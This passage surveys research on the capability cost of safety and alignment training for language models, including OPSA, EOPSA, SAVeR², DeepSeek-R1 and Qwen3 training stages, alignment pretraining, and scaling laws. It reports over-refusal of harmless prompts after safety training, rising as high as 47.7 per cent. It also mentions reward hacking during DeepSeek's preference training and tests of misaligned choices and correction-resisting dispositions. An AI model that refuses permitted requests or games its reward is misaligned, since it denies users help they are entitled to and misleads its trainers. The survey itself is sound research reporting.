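Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind MathIF, argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training on fixed texts, even rewritten ones, is a second source of loss, because the model is never trained on the answers it would actually give. Their method, OPSA, lets the model answer freely and corrects it token by token, using a frozen copy of the same model with an extra prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones.

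Fu and colleagues found that the two copies disagreed most in the first ten tokens of a response, where words such as "Sure" commit the model to complying. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of a refusal equal weight, so most of the training goes to tokens that don't determine whether the model complies.

EOPSA, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, published in September 2026, narrows the correction further. It works as follows:

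1. Before training, another language model sorts words on which the two copies disagree. It builds lists of those that signal a turn towards refusal, attention to intent, or risk.
2. The student, the copy in training, starts answering a harmful request without any special instruction.
3. The answer stops at a set length. To choose it, the researchers let the teacher, the frozen copy with the safety instruction, take over from the student's answers after 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens. They use the longest of these lengths at which the teacher still produces a safe answer at least 75 per cent of the time, and check again every 50 training steps.
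4. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the word each copy considers most likely. It keeps the position only if the pair matches the lists, as when the student would continue with "First" and the teacher with "But".
5. Training then reduces the average of D_KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) over the kept positions, and the cycle repeats for 200 steps of 32 requests each.

The selection keeps only about 2 per cent of tokens, or roughly nine per answer for Qwen3-14B. Training raised that model's average safety score from 79.6 to 99.2 and lowered its average on four reasoning tests from 80.41 to 79.87, a loss of 0.54 points. Qwen3-32B's safety score rose from 74.0 to 99.7, and its reasoning average fell by 0.34 points.

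Losses this small are hard to tell from zero. The 14B model's scores rose slightly on MATH-500 and GPQA and fell by about 1.5 points on each of two coding tests. On one of those tests, LiveCodeBench, the original model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across runs.

Refusals of harmless requests increased more noticeably. The 14B model's average refusal rate on two tests rose from 1.6 to 6.6 per cent (from 8 to 33 of the 500 prompts), and the 32B model's rose from 1.4 to 7.4 per cent.

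The trade-off also persists within this family of methods. In a version without the length limit or token selection, Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with the newly trained student every 100 steps. Qwen3-1.7B's safety score rose from 83.5 to 91.6, but its reasoning average fell from 60.5 to 55.4. Full EOPSA reached almost the same safety score, 91.2, with a reasoning average of 61.7, about six points higher than the other version's.

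### Removing the conflict between two gradients

SAVeR², by Sun and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning after a brief warm-up on 100 requests. For each request, a stronger model has written an assessment of the danger, a refusal and some safe alternatives. The model being trained then attempts each task in a large pool of safety and reasoning tasks several times. The researchers discard tasks it nearly always gets right and favour those of medium difficulty, because a task with no failures leaves nothing to correct.

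In the main stage, GPT-4o scores each reply to a harmful request on whether the chain of thought recognises the danger, whether the chain of thought and the answer are both free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The same training run also rewards correct results on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.

Each training step therefore produces two gradients, directions in which to move the weights. Call the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, a step that improves safety worsens reasoning. SAVeR² then replaces the safety gradient with

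g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part that opposes reasoning and keeps the rest. With only two weights, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 1), the corrected gradient is (0, 1). If the inner product isn't negative, g_s stays as it is.

Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining tax is at most

(L / 2) Σ η_t² ‖g̃_s + β g_r‖²

where η_t is the step size at step t, β is the weight on reasoning, and L limits how sharply the reasoning objective can curve. Small steps make this bound small. But the guarantee covers only the reasoning tasks that supply g_r, and the method deliberately chooses those that conflict least with safety. The skills most at risk may therefore have the least protection.

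Across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, DeepSeek's distilled models gained an average of 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, lost 0.7 at 7 billion and gained 0.5 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss of ten problems out of 166, but a gain in general knowledge partly offset this in its average. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

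The intervention also included extra training on mathematics and code, which may have hidden some of the damage from safety training. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning data, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the gradient correction lowered the scores by 2.5 and 1.2 points, respectively.

Over-refusal is again the larger drawback. DeepSeek's 7B model originally refused 4.7 per cent of harmless prompts on three tests. After SAVeR² training it refused 47.7 per cent, or 22.3 per cent if the training also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7 per cent.

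### Better methods or newer models

Safety training lowered one 32B reasoning model's score by 15 points in March 2025 and another's by a third of a point in September 2026. The smaller drop does not necessarily mean that newer models lose less capability when they are made safe.

The studies are much further apart in time than the models they tested. DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April. The training method also changed between the two experiments, from full fine-tuning on fixed refusals to correcting a few tokens of the model's own answers. The first experiment used only GPQA to measure reasoning, while the second averaged four tests, including one on which Qwen3-32B already scored 97.5 per cent and had little room to show a change. The second also had a harder safety target, which covered jailbreaks as well as plain requests. The choice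 of benchmark can't account for the whole difference, because Qwen3-14B lost nothing on GPQA either.

Even on the same models, the loss in reasoning depends heavily on the training method. Within months of the first report, Xue and Mirzasoleiman largely removed the loss on DeepSeek's January 2025 models, using the same refusal data. When Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B with the old method in 2026, the model's reasoning average still fell from 68.4 to 47.0.

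Keeping the method fixed is harder, but Liu and colleagues applied several methods to three models. Of these methods, STAR-1 (2025) is the useful one here because it predates EOPSA by more than a year.

| Model | Original reasoning average | Points lost with STAR-1 | Points lost with EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.65 | 2.04 | 0.36 |
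| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.79 | 5.51 | 1.06 |

With either method, the oldest model lost the least, the opposite of what we would expect if the loss shrank with each generation. But it is also the largest of the three, and it had been trained to imitate the writing of DeepSeek-R1, which produced the STAR-1 chains of thought. Its size or its familiarity with the text could explain the order as well as its age could. The comparison also somewhat favored EOPSA, because Liu and colleagues selected its best checkpoint but ran STAR-1 with its published settings.

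Differences between studies are large enough to hide a modest trend. Liu and colleagues found that training on the STAR-1 dataset lowered the performance of DeepSeek's 7B model by 0.4 points, while Sun and colleagues, a team with the same two lead researchers, found a loss of 4.0. Their benchmarks differ, but on the three that both used, the average losses were still 1.1 and 4.0. Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points from training s1.1-7B on the same dataset.

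Better methods can make the capability loss appear to shrink across generations even when newer models lose more than older ones under the same method. Suppose an old method makes the older generation lose 15 points and the newer one 20, while a new method makes them lose 0.5 points and 1 point. If researchers test each generation only with the method of its day, they will report that the loss fell from 15 points to 1.

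A developer deciding whether to train for safety can already benefit from that fall, because the better method is available. Whether it continues depends on researchers finding further improvements, or on the present methods working equally well on future models.

None of these studies applies both an old and a new method to successive model releases of the same size, which would separate the two effects. Fu and colleagues apply OPSA to two models with 8 billion parameters, but these are not successive releases, since one is a Qwen3 model and the other comes from DeepSeek's distilled series.

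## What developers report from their own training pipelines

The studies of safety training started with finished models that other organisations had released. Developers can also score their own models after each stage of training, and several have published the results. These scores come from the pipelines that produced widely used models, so they reflect any precautions the developers took to limit capability losses. They are harder to interpret than results from a designed experiment, because a company building a product rarely runs the control that would isolate the effect of one intervention.

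### InstructGPT and the mixing of old data

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with RLHF in 2022, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks. They name SQuAD, which consists of questions about a passage; DROP, which is similar but requires some counting or arithmetic; HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a description; and translation from French into English.

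To fix this, they mixed two kinds of training update. One raised the reward, as before, and the other made ordinary pretraining text more likely, as in pretraining. This greatly reduced the losses, and the contractors liked the resulting answers just as much. Most of the loss therefore came from the model forgetting what it was no longer trained on, rather than from learning to please the contractors, and a little continued training prevented the forgetting. Sheikh similarly found that including a small share of old solutions in each batch protected a reasoning model.

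The benchmarks on which scores fell also had little to do with what OpenAI's customers wanted. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, 45.6 per cent asked the model to write something, and only 2.6 per cent asked questions about a supplied text, the kind of task in SQuAD and DROP. Although RLHF lowered the SQuAD score, it made the model more reliable at closely related work. On customers' tasks that required the model to use only information from a supplied text, including summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

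### DeepSeek-R1 from stage to stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for five versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model. All five derive from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.

1. R1-Zero came from reinforcement learning on the base model, with rewards only for correct answers and for marking off the reasoning.
2. Dev1 came from supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data.
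3. Dev2 added reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a further reward for keeping to one language.
4. Dev3 came from supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, which covered both reasoning and other tasks such as writing.
5. R1 added reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness together.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
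| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

Between R1-Zero and Dev1, IFEval rises by 25.1 points and AIME falls by 18.9, an apparent loss of 0.75 AIME points for each IFEval point gained. After that, the two scores rise together. AIME is back at R1-Zero's level by Dev3, and R1 scores 1.9 points above R1-Zero, or about half a problem out of 30. GPQA and CNMO never fully recover, and R1 scores 4.3 points below R1-Zero on GPQA and 9.3 points below it on CNMO.

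The apparent trade at the start is misleading, though, because Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base for both rounds of supervised fine-tuning, so Dev1 had no gains from R1-Zero's training to lose. V3-Base scored 15.6 per cent on AIME when R1-Zero's training began. The cold start raised that score by about 43 points, and Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with R1-Zero to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

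R1's lasting deficits on GPQA and CNMO are hard to interpret for a similar reason. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU hours, while R1's took about 41,000. R1 may do worse on those two tests because it had less reinforcement learning, or because it also had to learn to write readable answers and follow instructions, and the published scores don't show which.

Only two of the steps continue training the same weights. From Dev1 to Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and left the IFEval score almost unchanged. But in the MathIF experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics made a small Qwen model worse at following instructions. The results may differ because Dev1 had already learned to follow instructions in ordinary conversation, or because mathematical training affects performance on IFEval's everyday writing tasks less than on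 MathIF's problems.

Instruction-following and reasoning both improved from Dev3 to R1. The IFEval score rose by 5.2 points and the AIME score by 1.7, and the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, rose from 1746 to 2029. The score on a test of short factual questions in Chinese was one of the few to drop, from 66.9 to 63.7.

This final stage combined reasoning problems with training on human preferences, so its net gain could hide a loss of capability from the preference training. Only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps used general instruction data and preference rewards. DeepSeek kept that part short because longer training on the preference reward led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. The supplement gives an example in which the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces problems declines. A developer that trained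 longer on the same reward would have measured a larger loss of capability.

DeepSeek also made an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model as R1. V3 scores 86.1 on IFEval and 39.2 on AIME, while R1 scores 83.3 and 79.8. R1's whole pipeline therefore produced about twice V3's AIME score, with instruction-following 2.8 points lower. This tradeoff strongly favours R1 for users unless their work is almost entirely formatting.

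### A reward for reasoning in one language

R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. To prevent this in R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

When the target language is English, a chain of thought with 90 English words out of 100 would score 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, so it could outweigh a small loss of accuracy.

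In a test described in the supplement, DeepSeek ran the same reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without this reward. The model mixed languages more and more over about 5,000 steps without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept it anyway because people find the output easier to read.

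This test is much closer to a controlled experiment than the comparison of stages, because the runs differ only in one term of the reward. But DeepSeek published the results as curves on a graph without final figures, so readers can't calculate exactly how much capability was lost for a given gain in controllability. The test also used a model about a hundredth of R1's size.

### Qwen3: two modes in one model

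Qwen3's switch for turning reasoning on and off is itself a form of controllability. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining. The first two taught the model to reason, through fine-tuning on long chains of thought and then reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third, called thinking mode fusion, fine-tuned it on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. The fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools.

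Unlike DeepSeek, the Qwen team started each stage from the weights the previous stage produced, so its scores are before-and-after measurements of the same model. The scores are for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, except in the mode-switching test, which uses both modes.

| Test | After reasoning training | After mode fusion | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching modes when told to | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |
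| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Keeping to a requested length | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Every measure of controllability rose at both stages, while AIME and LiveCodeBench scores fell at both. Over the two stages together, IFEval rose 12.0 points, AIME fell 2.4 and LiveCodeBench fell 2.7, a loss of about 0.2 points on each of those two tests for every point gained on IFEval. Most of the AIME loss came from fusion, and slightly more than half of the LiveCodeBench loss came from general reinforcement learning.

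Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to handle hard problems. They write that they "choose to accept this performance trade-off" to make the model more versatile. Developers rarely state so plainly that they noticed a loss of capability and released the model anyway.

The losses are small. On AIME, 2.4 points is less than one problem out of 30, though Yang and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck from individual attempts. The losses in the table remained even though they took a precaution similar to InstructGPT's. The reasoning examples in the fusion data were solutions the model had generated after the second stage, so it continued to train on reasoning in familiar text.

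Qwen3-235B-A22B, the larger model in the series, may have avoided the loss on AIME. Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on reasoning raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1, and the released model scores 85.7. They don't give the full set of stage scores for this model, so its coding performance could still have dropped. The models with 14 billion parameters or fewer did not go through the four stages and were instead trained to imitate the larger models in both modes.

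Mode fusion also let users limit the length of the model's reasoning, although nobody had trained the model for this. When the reasoning reaches the user's limit, software stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer. Yang and colleagues found that the fused model could then give a sensible answer from its unfinished reasoning. A score for switching modes doesn't include this benefit, so an exchange rate based on that score would omit it too.

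The comparison lacks a control model that received the same amount of additional training in mathematics and coding instead. If that model's AIME score had kept rising, the last two stages would have reduced performance by more than the measured 2.4 points. If its score had levelled off, 2.4 points would be about right, and if it had declined, 2.4 points would be too high.

### How the mixture of data changes the loss

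A developer that fuses two modes has to decide how many examples of each to use. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) varied that proportion in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, using a set of training and test problems called Fusion Bench. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on 1,500 long solutions to olympiad-level problems and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to primary-school problems. They repeated each run three times for each of three orders: long solutions first, short ones first, or the two interleaved.

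| Short solutions alongside 1,500 long ones | Accuracy with reasoning, hard problems | Accuracy without reasoning, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 22.4% | 68.5% |
| 500 | 22.2% | 68.0% |
| 750 | 21.6% | 69.6% |
| 1,500 | 19.2% | 68.3% |
| 3,000 | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| 4,500 | 19.8% | 70.5% |
| 6,000 | 19.9% | 70.1% |

Increasing the number of short solutions from 375 to 1,500 lowered accuracy with reasoning by an average of 3.2 points across the three orders, or 12 of the 375 test problems. Quadrupling the number again made no further difference to the average. The averages look more like a single drop between 750 and 1,500 short solutions than the consistent trend across the whole range that Cao and colleagues describe.

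Across all the combinations of proportion and order, each extra point of accuracy without reasoning was associated, on average, with 0.91 points less accuracy with reasoning. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence of an inherent tension between the two modes, though the relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation. Interleaving had the highest average accuracy without reasoning and tied for the highest with reasoning. Putting the short solutions last gave the lowest average in both modes, which is consistent with a model forgetting what it was trained on first.

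Two features of the experiment limit what developers can learn from it. Cao and colleagues held the number of long solutions fixed, so runs with more short solutions were also longer, and the effect of proportion can't be separated from that of quantity. They also cut off answers to the hard problems at 5,120 tokens, whereas the Qwen team allowed 38,912 on AIME. The long solutions came from problems that a 72-billion-parameter model nearly always solves, so an accuracy of about 20 per cent suggests that Qwen3-4B often reached the token limit before finishing. The proportion of short solutions might matter less, or differently, for a model that can finish its reasoning.

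Training on equal numbers of long and short solutions, in every order tested, still left the model better at the hard problems than before the experiment. The short solutions made this gain smaller, at least at that ratio, so the measured loss of capability depends on whether the baseline is the original model or the best available mixture.

### Alignment before the model becomes an assistant

Developers can also intervene before instruction training begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns how AI systems behave partly from what people write about them. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 per cent synthetic stories, articles and reports in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands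 of short scenarios.

On scenarios related to the documents, the model pretrained without the added text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained with it. A difference remained after both models went through the same instruction and safety training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34 per cent without the added text and 9 per cent with it.

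Tice and colleagues measured capability on seven benchmarks after that later training. They compared adding the documents throughout pretraining with adding them only near the end, either in midtraining (roughly the last tenth of pretraining) or in a short extra phase afterward.

| Test | No added documents | Throughout | Midtraining only | Short extra phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
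| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Average of all seven | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal, at two to four points on average, but some benchmarks changed more. Adding the documents throughout training lowered both ARC Easy and PIQA by 11 points. They also describe MMLU as largely consistent, but it fell by six points in both models that received the documents late.

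Late interventions seem to offer the better trade-off overall. The short extra phase used about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding it throughout, and roughly halved the average loss. After the later training, the misalignment rate was 15.2 per cent with the short phase and 13.2 per cent with synthetic text throughout.

Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU hours, too many for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs with different random seeds. The models that received documents throughout also saw the rest of their data in a different order. The small GSM8K gains in the late versions may therefore be due to chance, and so may some of the 11-point drops.

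In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a larger-scale test of the midtraining version. The researchers trained a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. One comparison model received documents about misaligned AI, and the other received no such documents. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach all three models to reason, without any safety training.

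The three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or on Codeforces problems. Most of the benefit disappeared too, so this is weak evidence that the tax disappears in a stronger model. The documents still affected behaviour in scenarios like those in the training text. On more realistic conversations, however, documents about aligned and misaligned AI led to similar scores on most tests, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, the averages for all three models were statistically indistinguishable. An intervention that barely changes behaviour outside its training text would probably have little effect on capability. The long reasoning training that followed could also have repaired an earlier loss, which was less likely with the shorter training used by Tice and colleagues.

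### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, another OpenAI team (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) ran the comparison that the other developers' records lack. They trained one model on their standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. They trained a second with the same amount of computing, but replaced 5 per cent of the mixture with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded traits including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

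The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that were not part of the training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. Its capability scores did not fall.

| Test | Standard mixture | With 5% beneficial-trait data | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 76.2 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (mathematics competition) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
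| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction-following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The gains on science and software engineering are statistically significant, so the reported scores show a clear negative alignment tax. Surprisingly, GPQA improved by nearly five points even though the model gave up a twentieth of the standard training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues don't offer a mechanism. Carefulness and honesty about uncertainty may help with difficult questions, or two training runs might differ by several points anyway. Repeating both runs would distinguish these explanations.

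They trained another model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant gain on a selection of the alignment tests. The original reward therefore seems to have improved the behaviour, not the conversations alone. Their table of capability scores omits the helpfulness model, so it is unclear what caused the gains in science and software.

The cost was a higher refusal rate, which rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent on everyday conversations and from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests. Many of the refusals on the alignment tests were appropriate, since those tests include requests that a model should decline. To check whether refusals explained the better alignment scores, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered, and the second model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

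### What selective publication hides

OpenAI's midtraining post reports no significant difference in capability but gives no capability scores. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so if each model answered each question once, a loss of several points could easily fail to reach significance. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the three models were nearly identical or the test was too small to separate them. DeepSeek's curves for the language reward are unlabelled, which causes a milder form of the same problem.

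Outsiders cannot check Qwen3's scores for switching modes (98.9), tool use, or keeping to a set length, because they come from tests that Alibaba built and kept in-house. The losses were on AIME and LiveCodeBench, which are public, so they are easier to verify than several of the gains.

Abandoned training recipes are harder to see. DeepSeek limited its preference training to 400 steps after observing reward hacking, and R1's scores describe the pipeline after that decision. If developers generally choose the recipe with the best balance of scores, their published capability losses will be lower than those of a typical first attempt. The published loss is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use the model, but it is less useful for judging how strongly controllability and reasoning conflict, because the benchmark table doesn't show how much effort went into reducing the loss.

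Developers' motives also affect which losses they publish. Ouyang and colleagues reported falling benchmark scores together with a method for restoring them, and a team with no remedy has less reason to publicise a decline. Developers do sometimes publish disappointing results, as OpenAI did with midtraining even though the method had largely failed.

These reporting habits matter more for a trend than for a single model. InstructGPT's losses were in reading comprehension, common sense and translation, while Qwen3's were in competition mathematics and coding, and neither developer reported stage-by-stage results on the other's tests. If the next Qwen report included only the stages or benchmarks where scores improved, the published capability loss would fall to zero from one generation to the next, even if the actual loss on AIME had doubled.

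## How the cost varies with model size

Developers rarely report the same intervention on more than one model, whereas a size sweep tests it on several sizes of the same design. In the first sweeps, in 2021 and 2022, small models lost capability and large ones did not. In later experiments, the loss still mostly shrinks with size, but less consistently, and at least one kind of loss grows.

### Prompting and preference training

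Askell and colleagues tried their 4,600-word prompt on seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used two coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, in which the model writes a short Python function from a description. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better. The researchers think the prompt confused the small models, which is plausible because it put fourteen unrelated conversations before a programming problem.

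On a third test, Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt instead caused a small loss at every model size, with no significant trend. Changing the layout of the question affected scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still make large models less capable.

When a passage began with toxic text, the prompt also reduced the toxicity of the larger models' continuations by a wider margin. The trade-off between coding performance and behaviour therefore improved with size, because the larger models lost less on the coding tests and their behaviour improved more.

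Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with RLHF and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, OpenBookQA and the easy and hard parts of ARC. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average score of the smaller models and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. These two models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues put the crossover at about 10 billion parameters, but they had no model between roughly 3 and 13 billion, so it could be anywhere in that range.

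RLHF had a similar effect on HumanEval, although the researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gained only modestly, and adding a prompt to the original coding model worked slightly better than RLHF. That fits the idea that the gain came mostly from better use of abilities the model already had.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerated the contrast between small and large models. Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones. They also collected human feedback on text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the resulting preference scores may have suited large models' answers better than small models' answers.

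The 10-billion-parameter threshold doesn't seem to apply to more recent models. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models for safety with EOPSA, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost the most reasoning ability, but only about one point. Small models may have improved since 2022, or this training method may reduce their abilities less.

The conflict between two kinds of controllability, helpfulness and harmlessness, was also smaller in larger models. Bai and colleagues trained preference models to judge both. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 per cent in the largest.

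### Asking for a format

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested a much lighter intervention, asking models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and compared the scores with those for free-form answers. The study tested two model sizes from each of two developers. The table gives the points lost from the format request alone, averaged over the four formats, with reasoning switched off. Negative numbers are gains. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

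| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | ZebraLogic | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| OLMo3-7B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 4.3 | 2.2 | −3.8 | 0.9 |

The larger model lost less on average in both pairs, but the two sizes lost almost the same amount on mathematics, and the larger Qwen3 model lost more on GPQA. OLMo3.1-32B's low average loss depends on its gain in logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues attribute such gains to quirks of particular models, such as faulty free-form answers. The developer mattered at least as much as size, since OLMo3-7B lost less than Qwen3-32B.

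Model size made more difference to writing quality. When Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX output and judged only the prose, quality fell by 10.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.8 for Qwen3-32B. On MathIF, the relative loss for Qwen3 models also mostly shrank with size.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the uneven results to how much capacity the model has to spare on the task. In its tests, structured output lowered a Claude Haiku model's score by 36 points and left Claude Sonnet 4.6 unaffected at about 89 per cent. On the harder AIME problems, JSON lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger tier, from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent, more than doubling its error rate. If spare capacity is the cause, a comparison of model sizes on a single benchmark could show no loss for the largest models only because the questions are easy for them. The same models might still lose points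 on harder questions.

### A law for forgetting

Interventions that change the weights can also make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how this depends on size. They pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. Forgetting was the rise in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the kind of text it first learned from. Their formula is:

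forgetting = A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning text, and p the share of pretraining text mixed back in. The researchers fitted A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text.

For scientific papers α is 0.74, so making a model ten times as large cuts forgetting, excluding the constant E, by a factor of about 5.5. For general web text α is 0.32, and the same increase cuts it only by about half. With 30 million tokens of scientific papers and no pretraining text mixed in, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. More than half of the 0.11 is E, which doesn't shrink with model size.

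The formula can also be used to compare the effects of model size and training method. For scientific papers, B is 544, so making 1 per cent of the training mixture pretraining text protects the model as much as multiplying its parameter count, N, by 1 + 544 × 0.01, or about 6.4. For a set of mathematics problems, B is 9,135, and the same 1 per cent is equivalent to a 92-fold increase in size. Changing the mixture between two releases could therefore easily affect the loss more than changing the model's size.

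Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary documents rather than refusals or instructions, and their largest model is small by current standards. They also measured text prediction rather than task performance. Still, their law is the most direct one available for capability lost through further training, and they found, as Bai and colleagues did, that smaller models lose more.

### Canale's exponents

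In Canale's law for alignment burden, B(N) = aN^α, where N is model size, how to interpret α depends on the developer's budget. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the share that goes to alignment is proportional to N^(α−1). When the model doubles in size, an α of 0.5 raises the burden by 41 per cent but lowers its share of the budget by 29 per cent. An α of 1 doubles the burden and leaves the share unchanged. An α of 1.5 nearly triples the burden and raises the share by 41 per cent, a case Canale calls alignment debt. The burden itself shrinks as models grow only if α is negative.

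Canale preregistered a pilot experiment, which means fixing the design and the rules for judging the results in advance. It used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the same LoRA training at every size. The models answered questions with two options, and the training aimed to correct one of three faults:

- false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, with a target of at most 10 per cent
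- risky stated dispositions, such as choosing power or resisting correction, with a target of at most 5 per cent
- sycophancy, or agreeing with an opinion the user has just stated, with a target of at most 55 per cent agreement, where 50 is the reference level

Canale counted the examples each model needed and converted the counts into compute. Training on one example takes compute proportional to model size, N, so the exponent for compute is one more than the exponent for examples. Canale later repeated the first two corrections on five Qwen3 base models. The intervals in brackets account for testing several exponents at once.

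| Fault corrected | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | −0.53 (−1.33 to 0.00) |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 0.30 (−0.43 to 0.82) |
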